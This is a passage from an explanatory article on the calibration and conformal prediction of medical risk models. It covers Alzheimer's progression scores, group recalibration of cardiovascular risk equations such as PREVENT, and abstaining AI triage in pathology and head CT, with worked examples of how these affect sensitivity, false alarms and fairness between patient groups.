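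| Deep mixed-effects model | 0.495 → 0.412 | 0.495 → 0.411 | 98.4% → 94.2% |

Calibration narrowed the bands of the last two models, and their sensitivity fell slightly. Calibration can widen or narrow a band to correct its width, so a clinic can't count on it to find more patients.

### The cautious score ranks patients worse

The AUC fell in all ten comparisons. For the deep kernel Gaussian process, the best of the five models by this measure, it fell from 0.716 to 0.435. An AUC of 0.435 means a random stable patient gets a higher risk score than a random progressor 56.5% of the time. Six of the ten cautious scores had an AUC below 0.5. For every cautious score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of sensitivity, was below the 35.8% expected from random flagging.

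A score can rank patients badly and still have high sensitivity. When a score is close to useless, Youden's index is nearly the same at every threshold, so the threshold that maximizes it can easily be one that flags almost everyone. The deep mixed-effects model's uncalibrated cautious score is an extreme case. It had the highest sensitivity of all, 98.4%, but its AUC was 0.412 and it flagged about 692 of the 720 patients.

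A probable reason for the poor ranking lies in the formula, although the researchers didn't test it. The cautious score subtracts qσ/T from the ordinary score. Bands widen with time, but if they widen more slowly than T grows, this term is largest for the patients with the shortest follow-up. Take two invented patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Months to last visit | 6 | 48 |
| Forecast change (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.48 |
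| Margin either way | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary score | 0 | −0.010 |
| Cautious score | −0.020 | −0.0175 |

At the headline thresholds, the ordinary score flags only B, whose hippocampus the model expects to shrink quickly. The cautious score flags only A, for whom the model expects no change, because A's last scan came after six months. Follow-up in the study ranged from 0 to 153 months for stable patients and from 0 to 142 months for progressors, so the term could vary enormously. (At zero months the formula has no value, and the researchers don't explain how they scored such patients.)

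Differences in follow-up can also inflate the AUC. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, a study of 741 ADNI patients, started with a model whose AUC was 0.934. The AUC dropped to 0.833 when the study limited follow-up to four years for both progressors and stable patients, because the length of a patient's record had partly revealed whether the patient progressed. In the hippocampal study, mean follow-up was nearly the same in the two groups, at 23.5 months for progressors and 22.5 for stable patients. Dividing by T would then add mostly noise, which would pull the AUC towards 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 would need an additional cause, such as more very short records among the stable patients.

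Scoring everyone at the same horizon, say 24 months, would test this explanation. On their project page, Tassopoulou and colleagues define the end point as the patient's final follow-up visit. A clinic would have to use a fixed horizon anyway, because it can't know the date of that visit when the patient first comes in. With a fixed horizon, the extra term would depend only on σ, and the cautious score could still be useful if progressors were harder to forecast than stable patients.

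### The two illustrated patients

The researchers illustrate the method with plots of two patients' records. One is the progressor described at the start. Calibration lowered this patient's cautious score by 0.009, from −0.011 to −0.020, and the threshold by 0.008, from −0.012 to −0.020. To three decimal places, the score was 0.001 above the first threshold, on the wrong side, and exactly on the second. The wider band barely changed this patient's position relative to the other patients.

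The other patient had MCI and stayed stable. The uncalibrated network flagged this patient and the calibrated one did not. The researchers write that the wider band raised the cautious score above the threshold. But a wider band around the same forecast can only lower the score, because it moves the lower edge down, so either the retrained network made a milder forecast or the threshold dropped further than the score did.

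Tassopoulou and colleagues suggest from these two cases that calibration can catch progressors who would otherwise be missed and also reduce false alarms. On the project page, they state that the cautious score reduced false alarms among stable patients. But by the arithmetic used above, their tables show that false alarms rose in all ten comparisons and roughly doubled, from 202 to about 398, for the uncalibrated deep kernel Gaussian process.

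### Thresholds, intervals and labels

The researchers describe choosing each threshold on the same 720 patients whose results they report, and mention no separate group. *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues) examines this practice in studies of a depression questionnaire, which often use one small sample both to choose the cut-off and to estimate its accuracy. With 258 progressors, the practice probably overstates accuracy only modestly, and it affects both scores. The bigger problem is that the thresholds were not set to flag the same share of patients, so one score flagged 61% and the other 83%.

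The published confidence intervals don't show how certain the gain is. In the appendix, each model has the same intervals for its ordinary and cautious scores, and several intervals don't contain their own estimate. For example, the uncalibrated DRMC network's ordinary score has a sensitivity of 67.1%, with an interval from 69.3% to 91.9%. The researchers seem to have computed the intervals for the cautious score and copied them into the ordinary score's row. The main text gives the headline sensitivity as 91.5% plus or minus 9.5 points, a range that extends above 100%.

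If the appendix is right, the interval for the headline sensitivity runs from 66.7% to 95.6%, much wider than the roughly 88% to 95% that sampling error alone would produce at a fixed threshold. Perhaps the researchers chose a new threshold in each resample and it varied widely, as expected with a nearly flat Youden curve. If so, a clinic that set its threshold using a different sample of patients might see a quite different sensitivity.

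Some of the false alarms may also be progressors whom the study didn't follow for long enough. A patient whose last visit came at six months counts as stable even if dementia began a year later. For such incomplete records, Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, put conformal bands around each patient's predicted chance of remaining free of the event over time, and approximately control the share of flagged patients who are false alarms. The test on hippocampal volume controlled neither that share nor sensitivity, because its guarantee covers only the volumes.

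### When the extra false alarms are worth it

Tassopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious score often lowers precision and AUC. They present it as a complement to the ordinary score for uses such as early screening or selecting trial participants, where they say high sensitivity often matters more than avoiding false alarms.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend judging such claims by net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true cases after weighting them by how many a clinic would accept per case. If a clinic accepts r false alarms for each progressor found, the net benefit in this group, counted in progressors, is

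progressors found − false alarms / r.

With the calibrated DRMC network alone, the ordinary score is best when r is below about 2.5, because the cautious score finds 45 more progressors but adds 111 false alarms. When r is above about 4.5, flagging everyone is better, because it finds the last 22 progressors with 100 more false alarms. The cautious score is best only between these values, for a clinic that would act at a risk of roughly 18% to 29%.

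Even that range disappears if the clinic can also choose the uncalibrated deep kernel Gaussian process, because at any value of r, either that model's ordinary score or flagging everyone has a higher net benefit than the headline cautious score. The model's ordinary score found 207 progressors with 202 false alarms, which is more progressors and fewer false alarms than DRMC's ordinary score. At r = 4, its net benefit is 207 − 202/4 = 156.5, compared with 236 − 362/4 = 145.5 for the headline cautious score.

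The researchers' case is strongest when the next step is cheap and safe, as a blood test might be. Practical Neurology's *Plasma p-tau217 Clock Models Estimate Time to Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* describes models that used a form of tau in the blood to predict the age at which symptoms began, with a median error of about three to four years. If a clinic used such a test to sort flagged patients, a false alarm would lead to one blood draw. But the clinic could then test all 720 patients instead. Using the cautious score to choose whom to test would avoid 122 tests but miss 22 progressors, or one for every five or six tests avoided.

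Precision matters more when the next step is costly or risky. In their conference slides, Tassopoulou and colleagues list unnecessary treatment of healthy patients among the harms of wrong predictions. If a clinic treated everyone flagged by the headline cautious score, about three in five of those treated would be people who stayed stable during the study. The cautious score is a poor fit for trial selection for the same reason. A trial that enrolled 500 flagged patients would include about 198 progressors with the cautious score, 216 with the same network's ordinary score and 253 with the ordinary score of the deep kernel Gaussian process. Random enrolment would give 179. The cautious score would exclude fewer progressors from the trial, but it would lose much of the enrichment that selection is meant to provide.

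A more accurate model changes these numbers far more than a wider band does. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports label sets calibrated separately on progressors and stable patients. The sets included the label "progressor" for 91.8% of the true progressors, about the same sensitivity as the headline result. In internal tests, only about 54% of patients had that label in their set, and 30% had both labels and so remained undecided. The model, which had an AUC of about 0.86, had an easier task than the hippocampal forecasts because it used memory tests and scans from several visits, whereas they used one visit. Among patients from later phases of ADNI, the undecided share rose to 38%.

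### No results for APOE4 carriers

Tassopoulou and colleagues report detection results for all MCI patients together, with no breakdown by APOE4 status, sex or race. The results therefore don't show whether the people at highest genetic risk were among the 45 additional progressors detected or the 22 still missed. The test also used population-level bands, and the researchers didn't use their separately calibrated bands to flag anyone.

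Using the homozygotes' own, wider bands would flag more of those who progress, but also more of those who stay stable. A fair test would therefore compare these bands with the ordinary score using a separate threshold for homozygotes. That test would need more patients, since some of the cohort's 161 homozygotes are cognitively normal or already have dementia.

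## Recalibrating probabilities by group: tests on cardiovascular risk

Giving a group its own threshold has the same effect as recalibrating the group's scores without changing the threshold. The largest tests of recalibration by group concern cardiovascular disease.

American guidelines tie statins, which lower cholesterol, to fixed levels of cardiovascular risk, so a patient whose score is too low may not be offered one. Under the 2019 guideline, doctors considered a statin when a patient's chance of a heart attack, a stroke or death from heart disease within ten years reached 7.5%. They estimated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had separate formulas for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

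In March 2026, a new guideline replaced those equations with PREVENT, which doesn't use race. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* says doctors should now start treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% and may offer it from 3%. PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than the old ones (Guideline Central, *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*, 2026), so a patient who used to score 7.5% now scores about 4%. The main tests of recalibration by group predate this change and use the older equations or thresholds.

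### Correcting a shifted score

The usual method works on the log-odds of a risk p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). For each group, statisticians take patients whose outcomes are known and fit

log-odds(new score) = a + b × log-odds(old score).

The intercept a raises or lowers all the group's scores, and the slope b spreads them out or brings them closer together. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* uses this method to adapt diabetes models to African and European cohorts.

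Suppose a group has a true risk of 10% but a score of 6%, below the 7.5% threshold. A 6% risk means odds of 6 to 94, and a 10% risk means odds of 10 to 90, which are 1.74 times as high. With b left at 1, recalibration multiplies the odds of everyone in the group by 1.74. The 6% score becomes 10% and crosses the threshold, while a 4% score becomes 6.8% and stays below it. The clinic would flag the same patients if it kept the old scores and lowered the group's threshold to about 4.5%.

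As long as b is positive, the patients in a group keep their order, so the group's AUC doesn't change. Suppose 100 people all score 6%, but half have a true risk of 2% and half a true risk of 18%. Recalibration gives all of them 10%, the correct average, and the clinic treats the 50 high-risk people but also the 50 whose risk is 2%, because the model can't tell them apart.

PREVENT ranks publicly insured patients by risk less accurately than privately insured ones. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues applied it to American health records and measured how often, in a pair of patients, the one who had a cardiovascular event earlier also had the higher score. The figure was 0.787 within the privately insured group and 0.683 within the publicly insured group. Part of the gap may come from age, which varies less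 among people on Medicare, the public programme for older Americans. A correction that keeps each group's scores in the same order would not close the gap, because the measure depends only on that order.

### Correcting many overlapping groups

A patient can belong to several groups, so correcting one group's scores can upset another's. Multicalibration deals with this by repetition. The user lists the groups, and an algorithm finds one whose average score differs from its observed frequency of disease. It shifts the scores of everyone in that group by the difference, δ, and then looks for the next group, until every gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance. The process has to end, because each shift lowers the model's mean squared error by pδ², where p is the group's share of patients, and that error can't fall below zero. (This simple version, which checks only group averages, is also known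 as multiaccuracy. Full multicalibration repeats the check at each level of the score.)

The table shows how many percentage points too low the scores are in an invented population with four equal parts.

| Step | Poor women | Better-off women | Poor men | Better-off men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise women's scores by 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise poor patients' scores by 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
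| Lower better-off patients' scores by 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The average predicted risk is now right for women, men, poor patients and better-off patients, so the algorithm stops. Poor women still score one point too low, because the user didn't list them as a group.

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, avoided this by listing groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They applied an adapted multicalibration algorithm to the Pooled Cohort Equations in 1,021,041 members of an Israeli health insurer. Their 2019 workshop paper, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration*, reports a ratio comparing observed with predicted risk, where 1 means they match. The ratio was 1.01 overall, but it was above 1.49 in a fifth of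 the groups and below 0.81 in another fifth. After the correction, those limits were 1.07 and 0.97. The variance between groups fell by 98.8%, and the overall AUC hardly changed.

Barda and colleagues reserved 30% of the patients for testing, but these came from the same insurer as the rest. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) then tested the method on populations that differed from the original in place and time, or through migration (*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*). The method still reduced the groups' average calibration error by 71.8%.

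These results depend on large groups. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Barda and colleagues set a minimum of 5,000 people per group. Tassopoulou and colleagues' calibration set included about 29 APOE4 homozygotes. In a group that small, an observed progression rate of 40% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points, and that error would carry over to the corrected scores.

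Small groups also tend to look worse calibrated than they are. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) traces this to measures that ignore the direction of an error, so that chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 10% and are all scored at 10%, the observed frequency will still differ from the score by 2.4 percentage points on average. With 10,000 patients, the average difference is 0.24 points.

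### Calibration or equal error rates

Agata Foryciarz and colleagues at Stanford compared group recalibration with training a model to have similar rates of missed detections and false alarms in every group. Stanford HAI's *Ensuring the Fairness of Algorithms that Predict Patient Disease Risk* (2022) explains the study in plain language. The researchers pooled data on 25,619 people from six American cohorts and divided them into Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They then estimated the true risk of people who scored exactly at a guideline threshold.

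| Model | True risk at a score of 7.5% | True risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The model trained for equal error rates severely underestimated the risk of high-risk patients, giving a score of 20% to people whose risk was about 44%. This error was almost undetectable from the model's AUC, which was 0.822, compared with 0.827 for the ordinary model.

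Recalibration matched the guideline better, but it widened the differences between groups in missed detections at the 7.5% threshold, as expected from the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. It also seems to have harmed Black men at the higher threshold by turning overscoring into underscoring. Those who scored 20% had a true risk of 16.7% under the ordinary model and 27.1% after recalibration. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 19.2% to 39.6%. The researchers suspect that the problem arose because the recalibration set was small, with 2,562 people across all four groups.

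### Net benefit

Whether better calibration helps patients depends on how treatment affects them. Net benefit, the measure used earlier to judge the cautious score, weighs true cases against false alarms. At a risk threshold of 7.5%, it gives one true case the same weight as about 12 false alarms.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, adapted the idea to statins. From trial evidence they estimated that a moderate dose lowers a patient's risk by 27.5% of its starting value, and they assumed that the harm of treatment is the same for everyone. If 7.5% is the right threshold, the harm must exactly cancel the benefit there. Treating a person with true risk p therefore gains

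0.275 × (p − 0.075).

In the example above, the group had a true risk of 10%. Treating 1,000 such people would prevent 27.5 events and cause harm equivalent to 20.6 events, a net gain of about 7 events. The clinic forgoes that gain if it leaves their scores at 6%. If their true risk really were 6%, treating them would cause a net loss of about 4 events.

Pfohl and colleagues then trained models on the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans. They compared ordinary training on everyone with training a separate model for each group, and with methods that penalise differences between groups or focus on the group with the worst results. When they adjusted the threshold to each group's observed calibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. Alternatives that had looked better before the adjustment did so because they were better calibrated near the threshold.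 Strongly penalising differences in error rates reduced net benefit in every racial group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again.

This supports the simple approach of training one good model and then correcting its scores or thresholds by group. The evidence is weakened, though, because the researchers couldn't see the ten-year outcome for about 82% of the patients, who left the insurer, died or started a statin first. They gave extra weight to similar patients who remained, which works only if the records capture whatever made the others drop out. They also fitted the calibration curves on the test data, so their adjusted thresholds are somewhat better than a clinic could expect.

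### What PREVENT gets wrong, and for whom

PREVENT was meant to be more accurate across a diverse population, but studies from 2025 and 2026 still find differences between groups. Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California for up to ten years. The table gives the average predicted risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, divided by the observed risk, so a figure below 1 means the predicted risk was too low. The full equation adds blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and neighbourhood deprivation.

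| Group | Base equation | Full equation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Asian, all | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| South Asian | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Korean | 1.39 | 1.07 |

Pacific Islanders had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease after adjustment for age and sex, and both equations scored them too low. The extra information in the full equation made this worse, perhaps because most members had never had the added blood and urine tests.

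The Asian figures show that the effect of recalibration depends heavily on which groups are chosen. If Kaiser recalibrated the base equation for Asian members as a whole, it would divide their scores by about 1.18. Korean members' scores would still be about 18% too high. Scores for Filipino members, who had the highest adjusted rate of disease among the Asian groups, would go from slightly too high to about 10% too low. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues more generally that a score calibrated within one set of groups need not mean the same thing for two people, because each of them also belongs to other groups.

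A correction may not carry over to another hospital system either. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) covers 361,778 patients of Sutter Health in Northern California. The researchers fitted a line through observed and predicted risk, where a slope above 1 indicates that the equations scored risk too low. For heart attack and stroke, the slope was 1.21 for Black patients, 1.08 for white patients and 0.86 for Asian patients. Among the Asian groups, the equations overestimated risk most for Filipino patients (0.71), but at Kaiser, Filipino members had some of the smallest errors. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the difference. But calibration also varied widely among four American health systems with 270,320 patients, according to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT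 Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025).

### The case against automatic recalibration

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to recalibrating a model without first asking why its scores are wrong. They imagine a model that predicts cancer recurrence, built at hospital A and recalibrated at hospital B, where pathologists grade tumours differently. If hospital B then adopts hospital A's grading, the original model will work better there than the recalibrated one.

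Recalibration causes a more serious problem when treatment works. Suppose a group's risk without treatment is 10% and every member takes a statin. If statins reduce that risk by 27.5%, as Pfohl and colleagues assumed, 7.25% of the group will have an event. A hospital that recalibrates to this rate will give similar patients a score of 7.25% in future, just below the old threshold, and will withhold the statins that lowered the rate.

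PREVENT may already contain an error of this kind. ConsultantLive's *Pooled Cohort Equations Outperform PREVENT in Predicting ASCVD Risk Without Statins* reports that PREVENT underestimated risk in patients who weren't taking statins. According to Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT*, PREVENT's developers had not fully accounted for events that statins prevented. Recalibrating on treated and untreated patients together would preserve the error. Missing diagnoses have a similar effect because they make a sick group look healthy.

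Changing a model's intercept is also sometimes the wrong correction. Swaminathan and colleagues cite two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted the intercept. The models came from a younger population, in which weight and cholesterol had a different relationship to dementia. They also argue that changing the intercept for an ethnic group amounts to adding race to the model, which many researchers oppose unless there is a strong causal reason for it. In PREVENT, this would reintroduce race, which the developers had removed.

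Defenders of recalibration can reply that waiting also harms patients. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves give the example of a model that estimates a 2% risk of a heart attack for a patient whose risk is 40%, and the patient goes without preventive treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues advise hospitals to consider updating a model when they find it poorly calibrated. The critics concede that a hospital may lack the expertise and data to find the cause of poor calibration, and they accept recalibration once someone has looked into the causes.

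Some causes also have direct remedies. Pfohl and colleagues ended a patient's follow-up when the patient started a statin, and they recommend checking calibration against a better measure of illness when the recorded one is biased. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used multicalibration to match published death rates by age and sex, but left out other illnesses because of doubts about the quality of the figures for them.

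Effective treatment and missed diagnoses both lower the observed frequency of disease, so they can make correct scores look too high but not too low. A hospital that finds more events than its model predicted therefore has less reason to delay correcting its scores than one that finds fewer, provided it has ruled out chance and changes in how doctors record the disease. By this reasoning, raising scores for Kaiser's Pacific Islander members is safer than lowering them for its Korean members.

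## Tests of conformal prediction in other diseases

Outside dementia, most tests of conformal prediction let the model abstain. When the label set contains more than one diagnosis, the case goes to a clinician, and researchers usually don't count it as an error. Errors can therefore fall because the model detects more cases, or only because it classifies fewer patients. To tell which, a reader needs the number of missed cases with and without the method and the number of undecided patients, ideally for each group.

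### Referring doubtful prostate biopsies

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) used slides from a Swedish screening trial of men aged 50 to 69. The researchers used an AI system to check each biopsy for cancer. They calibrated the system's label sets at 99.9% confidence, separately on benign slides and on cancers, and tested the system on 794 slides from the same laboratory and scanners.

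| | AI alone | AI with conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (of 354) | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms (of 440 benign slides) | 4 | 0 |
| Cancers referred to a pathologist | 0 | 50 |
| Benign slides referred | 0 | 125 |

The AI didn't learn to recognise the other nine cancers. If its single-label answers were the same as before, those nine were among the 50 cancers it referred to a pathologist, along with 41 that it had got right. Whether the referred cancers are caught depends on the pathologist. Missing 2% of them would bring the total to about two missed cancers, and missing nine would bring it back to ten, so the method would have prevented none. Olsson and colleagues estimated that the AI and a pathologist together would raise the AUC from 99.7% to 99.9%, assuming that the pathologist read the referred slides as well as an expert.

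However, the referrals were well targeted. By the same reasoning, the 22% of slides that the AI referred contained 13 of its 14 errors, while a random 22% would have contained about three.

The study had too few calibration cases to support its 99.9% confidence level. Setting a separate threshold for each label at that level requires at least 999 calibration cases per label, and the researchers had 366 cancers and 471 benign slides. With these numbers, the standard method would put both labels in every set and refer every slide. Their software seems instead to have ruled out cancer whenever a slide looked less like cancer than all 366 calibration cancers did. On average, that rule misses one cancer in 367, rather than the one in 1,000 implied by 99.9% confidence. The test missed one cancer in 354, which is close to the rate expected under that rule.

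The system did much worse on 179 slides of rare tissue, which included unusual cancers and benign growths that resemble cancer. Errors fell from 44 to 3, which the researchers report as a fall from 25% to 2% of all slides. But the system referred 143 slides and classified only 36, so it got 8% of those it classified wrong. It cleared none of the 108 benign slides, referring 106 and calling the other two cancer. Without conformal prediction, the AI had classified 74 of them correctly. Among the 71 cancers, missed cases fell from 10 to 1, with 37 referred.

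The gap between 2% and 8% arises because conformal prediction limits the error rate across all patients, including the undecided ones. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so every undecided patient counts as a success. If the method tolerates errors in a share α of all patients and gives a single answer to a share s, the error rate among those answers can be as high as α/s. With 10% tolerated and 40% answered, up to a quarter of the answers can be wrong. *Act or Defer* addresses this with a method called StratCP, which controls the share of errors among the patients a clinic acts on and separately controls coverage among those it defers. *Act or Defer* reports tests of StratCP on eye disease and brain tumours.

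Conformal prediction can also increase errors where the original model was good. When Olsson and colleagues used it to grade the 354 cancers at 67% confidence, errors on the mildest grade rose from 26 to 49 of 172. The AI alone was wrong on 15% of these slides, but 67% confidence allows an error rate of 33%, so more prediction sets left out the correct grade. Raising the confidence level for that grade to 85% cut its errors to 20. Across all grades, errors then fell from 117 to 70, but correct single answers also fell, from 237 to 168.

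Normal pressure hydrocephalus is a treatable build-up of fluid in the brain that doctors can mistake for Alzheimer's disease. In a newer study, *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy*, Hofling, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) used spinal fluid to distinguish 120 patients with the condition from 152 with Alzheimer's disease, MCI or frontotemporal dementia. They report an accuracy of 94% for the first group and 97% for the second, and they used conformal prediction to mark the uncertain cases. Many hydrocephalus patients have a second disease. Of the 80 who had a brain biopsy, 58 also had both of the abnormal proteins typical of Alzheimer's disease. An uncertain result may describe such a patient correctly, and another test for hydrocephalus might not settle whether both diseases are causing symptoms.

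### Confident mistakes and gaps between groups

The main objection to abstention is that it can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. They used five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. As the models abstained more, average accuracy among the answered cases rose in all five datasets. For the group with the lowest accuracy, it rose slowly in one dataset, fell steadily in another, and both rose and fell in the other three.

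To see how this can happen, suppose a model reads scans for 100 patients in each of two groups, and the clinic withholds every uncertain answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 70 | 35 |
| Unsure and right | 15 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy before abstention | 85% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the answers that remain | 70 / 75 = 93% | 35 / 65 = 54% |

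Abstention removes most of the mistakes in group A because they are low-confidence predictions. In group B, most mistakes are made with high confidence, so they remain, and abstention discards more correct predictions than incorrect ones. Underscoring can produce these high-confidence mistakes because a very low score looks like a clear case.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity called the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Among answers given with confidence m, the ratio of right to wrong is then

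exp(2μm/σ²).

Abstention helps a group if the model is right more than half the time in it, because μ is then positive and the ratio grows with confidence. When accuracy is below half, μ is negative and the most confident answers are the least reliable. Jones and colleagues prove a more general version for symmetric distributions and show that abstention can widen a gap between groups even when it helps both. In a dataset of sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

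The most relevant test used models that detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have an effusion but no tube or other device. These patients' disease may still be undiagnosed. Everyone in this group has the disease, so accuracy is the same as sensitivity. As the model abstained more, sensitivity in this group first rose and then fell. At every threshold, it was lower than if the model had withheld the same numbers of right and wrong answers at random, regardless of group.

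This evidence covers the answers the model still gives, not the final diagnoses. The model can't make new mistakes by withholding answers. In the invented example, wrong answers fall by ten per 100 patients in both groups, from 15 to 5 in group A and from 40 to 30 in group B. If clinicians diagnose every referred patient correctly, both groups benefit equally and the gap in errors stays at 25 per 100. The gap widens if clinicians diagnose group A's referred patients more accurately than group B's, or if they come to trust the model's confident answers because its average accuracy has risen.

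Jones and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training models to minimise the error of whichever group had the highest error, which made accuracy more equal before any abstention. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained for the chest X-rays. The method requires group labels during training, so someone must already know that patients without chest tubes need protection.

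A model can also be uncertain about too many patients in a group, rather than confidently wrong about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that letting a model abstain can amplify disparities when its uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Patients in those groups are referred more often, which may mean a more careful diagnosis or a longer wait.

*Uncertainty in Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (Millar, Arnn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with synthetic records. With 1,200 people, the smaller racial groups generally made up a larger share of the least confident predictions than of the population. With 12,000 people, the difference was much smaller. The two smallest groups accounted for 0.2% and 0.3% of the records, or about two and four people in the smaller dataset, so the results for them in that dataset are unreliable. The researchers also chose the groups'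 risks arbitrarily. The study supports collecting more data from small groups, but it doesn't measure whether the model missed more cancers in them.

Tests on real patients rarely examine both problems together. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the standard fairness benchmarks for medical imaging don't measure what happens when a model defers to a clinician. Olsson and colleagues break down their main results by tissue type and cancer grade, but not by the men's age or ethnicity.

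### Cut-offs with a promised error rate

A model that can abstain needs two cut-offs. It rules a disease out below the lower one, rules it in above the higher one, and abstains in between. Several studies choose the cut-offs to keep error rates below a stated limit.

Garcia, Sarin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk stratification through class-conditional conformal estimation*, set two cut-offs for patients whom ambulance crews assess for heart trouble. They set one using only patients who had a major cardiac event within 30 days, to limit missed cases, and the other using patients who did not, to limit false alarms. They report that these cut-offs ruled out such events better than HEART, the usual score, and HEAR, a version of HEART without the blood test.

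*Performance of the HEART Score in pre-hospital settings* provides a baseline that a new cut-off has to improve on. The HEART score combines a patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Ambulance crews used the score on 331 patients with suspected heart trouble and classified 26% as low risk. Of these, 4.7% (about 4 of 86) were having a heart attack. The score's sensitivity was 91.7%.

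Across several datasets, the limit that Garcia and colleagues set on false alarms held 96% of the time, but the limit on missed cases held only 77% of the time. These failures may be consistent with the guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets. In the earlier example, with 19 true cases and a limit of 10%, the real miss rate would exceed 10% for about 42% of calibration sets. True cases are usually scarcer than non-cases, which makes the limit on missed cases less stable than the limit on false alarms. Even so, a limit on missed cases that fails nearly a quarter of the time is a weak basis for leaving someone with chest pain at home.

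In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (2024), Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues tested a different guarantee on head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. They sorted the scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, limiting the share of abnormal scans in the low-risk group and of normal scans in the high-risk group. For each candidate cut-off, they counted the errors among the calibration scans beyond it and calculated an upper confidence limit for the error rate. For each group, they chose the cut-off that left the fewest scans uncertain while keeping this limit within the guaranteed error rate.

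They calibrated on 3,000 scans whose labels came from radiologists' written reports. They then tested the cut-offs on the remaining report-labelled scans and on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had re-examined. The table shows the results when they promised that at least 95% of low-risk scans would be normal and at least 90% of high-risk scans abnormal. The first three rows show different ways of combining the AI's scores for a scan's slices, and the last shows a rule that a neuroradiologist designed.

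| | Low-risk scans that were normal, report labels | Low-risk scans that were normal, expert labels | Undecided, report labels | Undecided, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 94.2% | 87.3% | 3% | 4% |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 89.3% | 5% | 8% |
| Simple threshold | 96.3% | 94.2% | 19% | 23% |
| Hand-designed rule | 96% | 94% | 14% | 17% |

The guarantee for high-risk scans held in every case. The guarantee for low-risk scans, which protects against missed disease, failed for all three methods on the expert labels. With isotonic regression, 12.7% of the scans that the system classified as low-risk were abnormal, two and a half times the permitted share. Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues attribute the failure to the calibration labels, which came from ordinary reports that miss some abnormalities the expert found. Undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease causes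 the same problem.

Even if the guarantee held, it would allow many missed cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal and the system calls 800 low-risk. If 95% of those 800 are normal, the other 40 are abnormal, so the system misses 40% of the cases. An error limit set on true cases alone, like the one in the cardiac study, doesn't have this weakness.

False alarms fell from 233 to 8, with 14% of scans left undecided. False alarms made up 45% of flagged scans before and 5% after, so the system flagged about 518 scans at first and about 160 later. It therefore also flagged fewer abnormal scans, about 152 instead of about 285. The other 133 moved to the uncertain group, where a radiologist would look at them without urgency, or to the low-risk group.

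### High coverage, many unreviewed deaths

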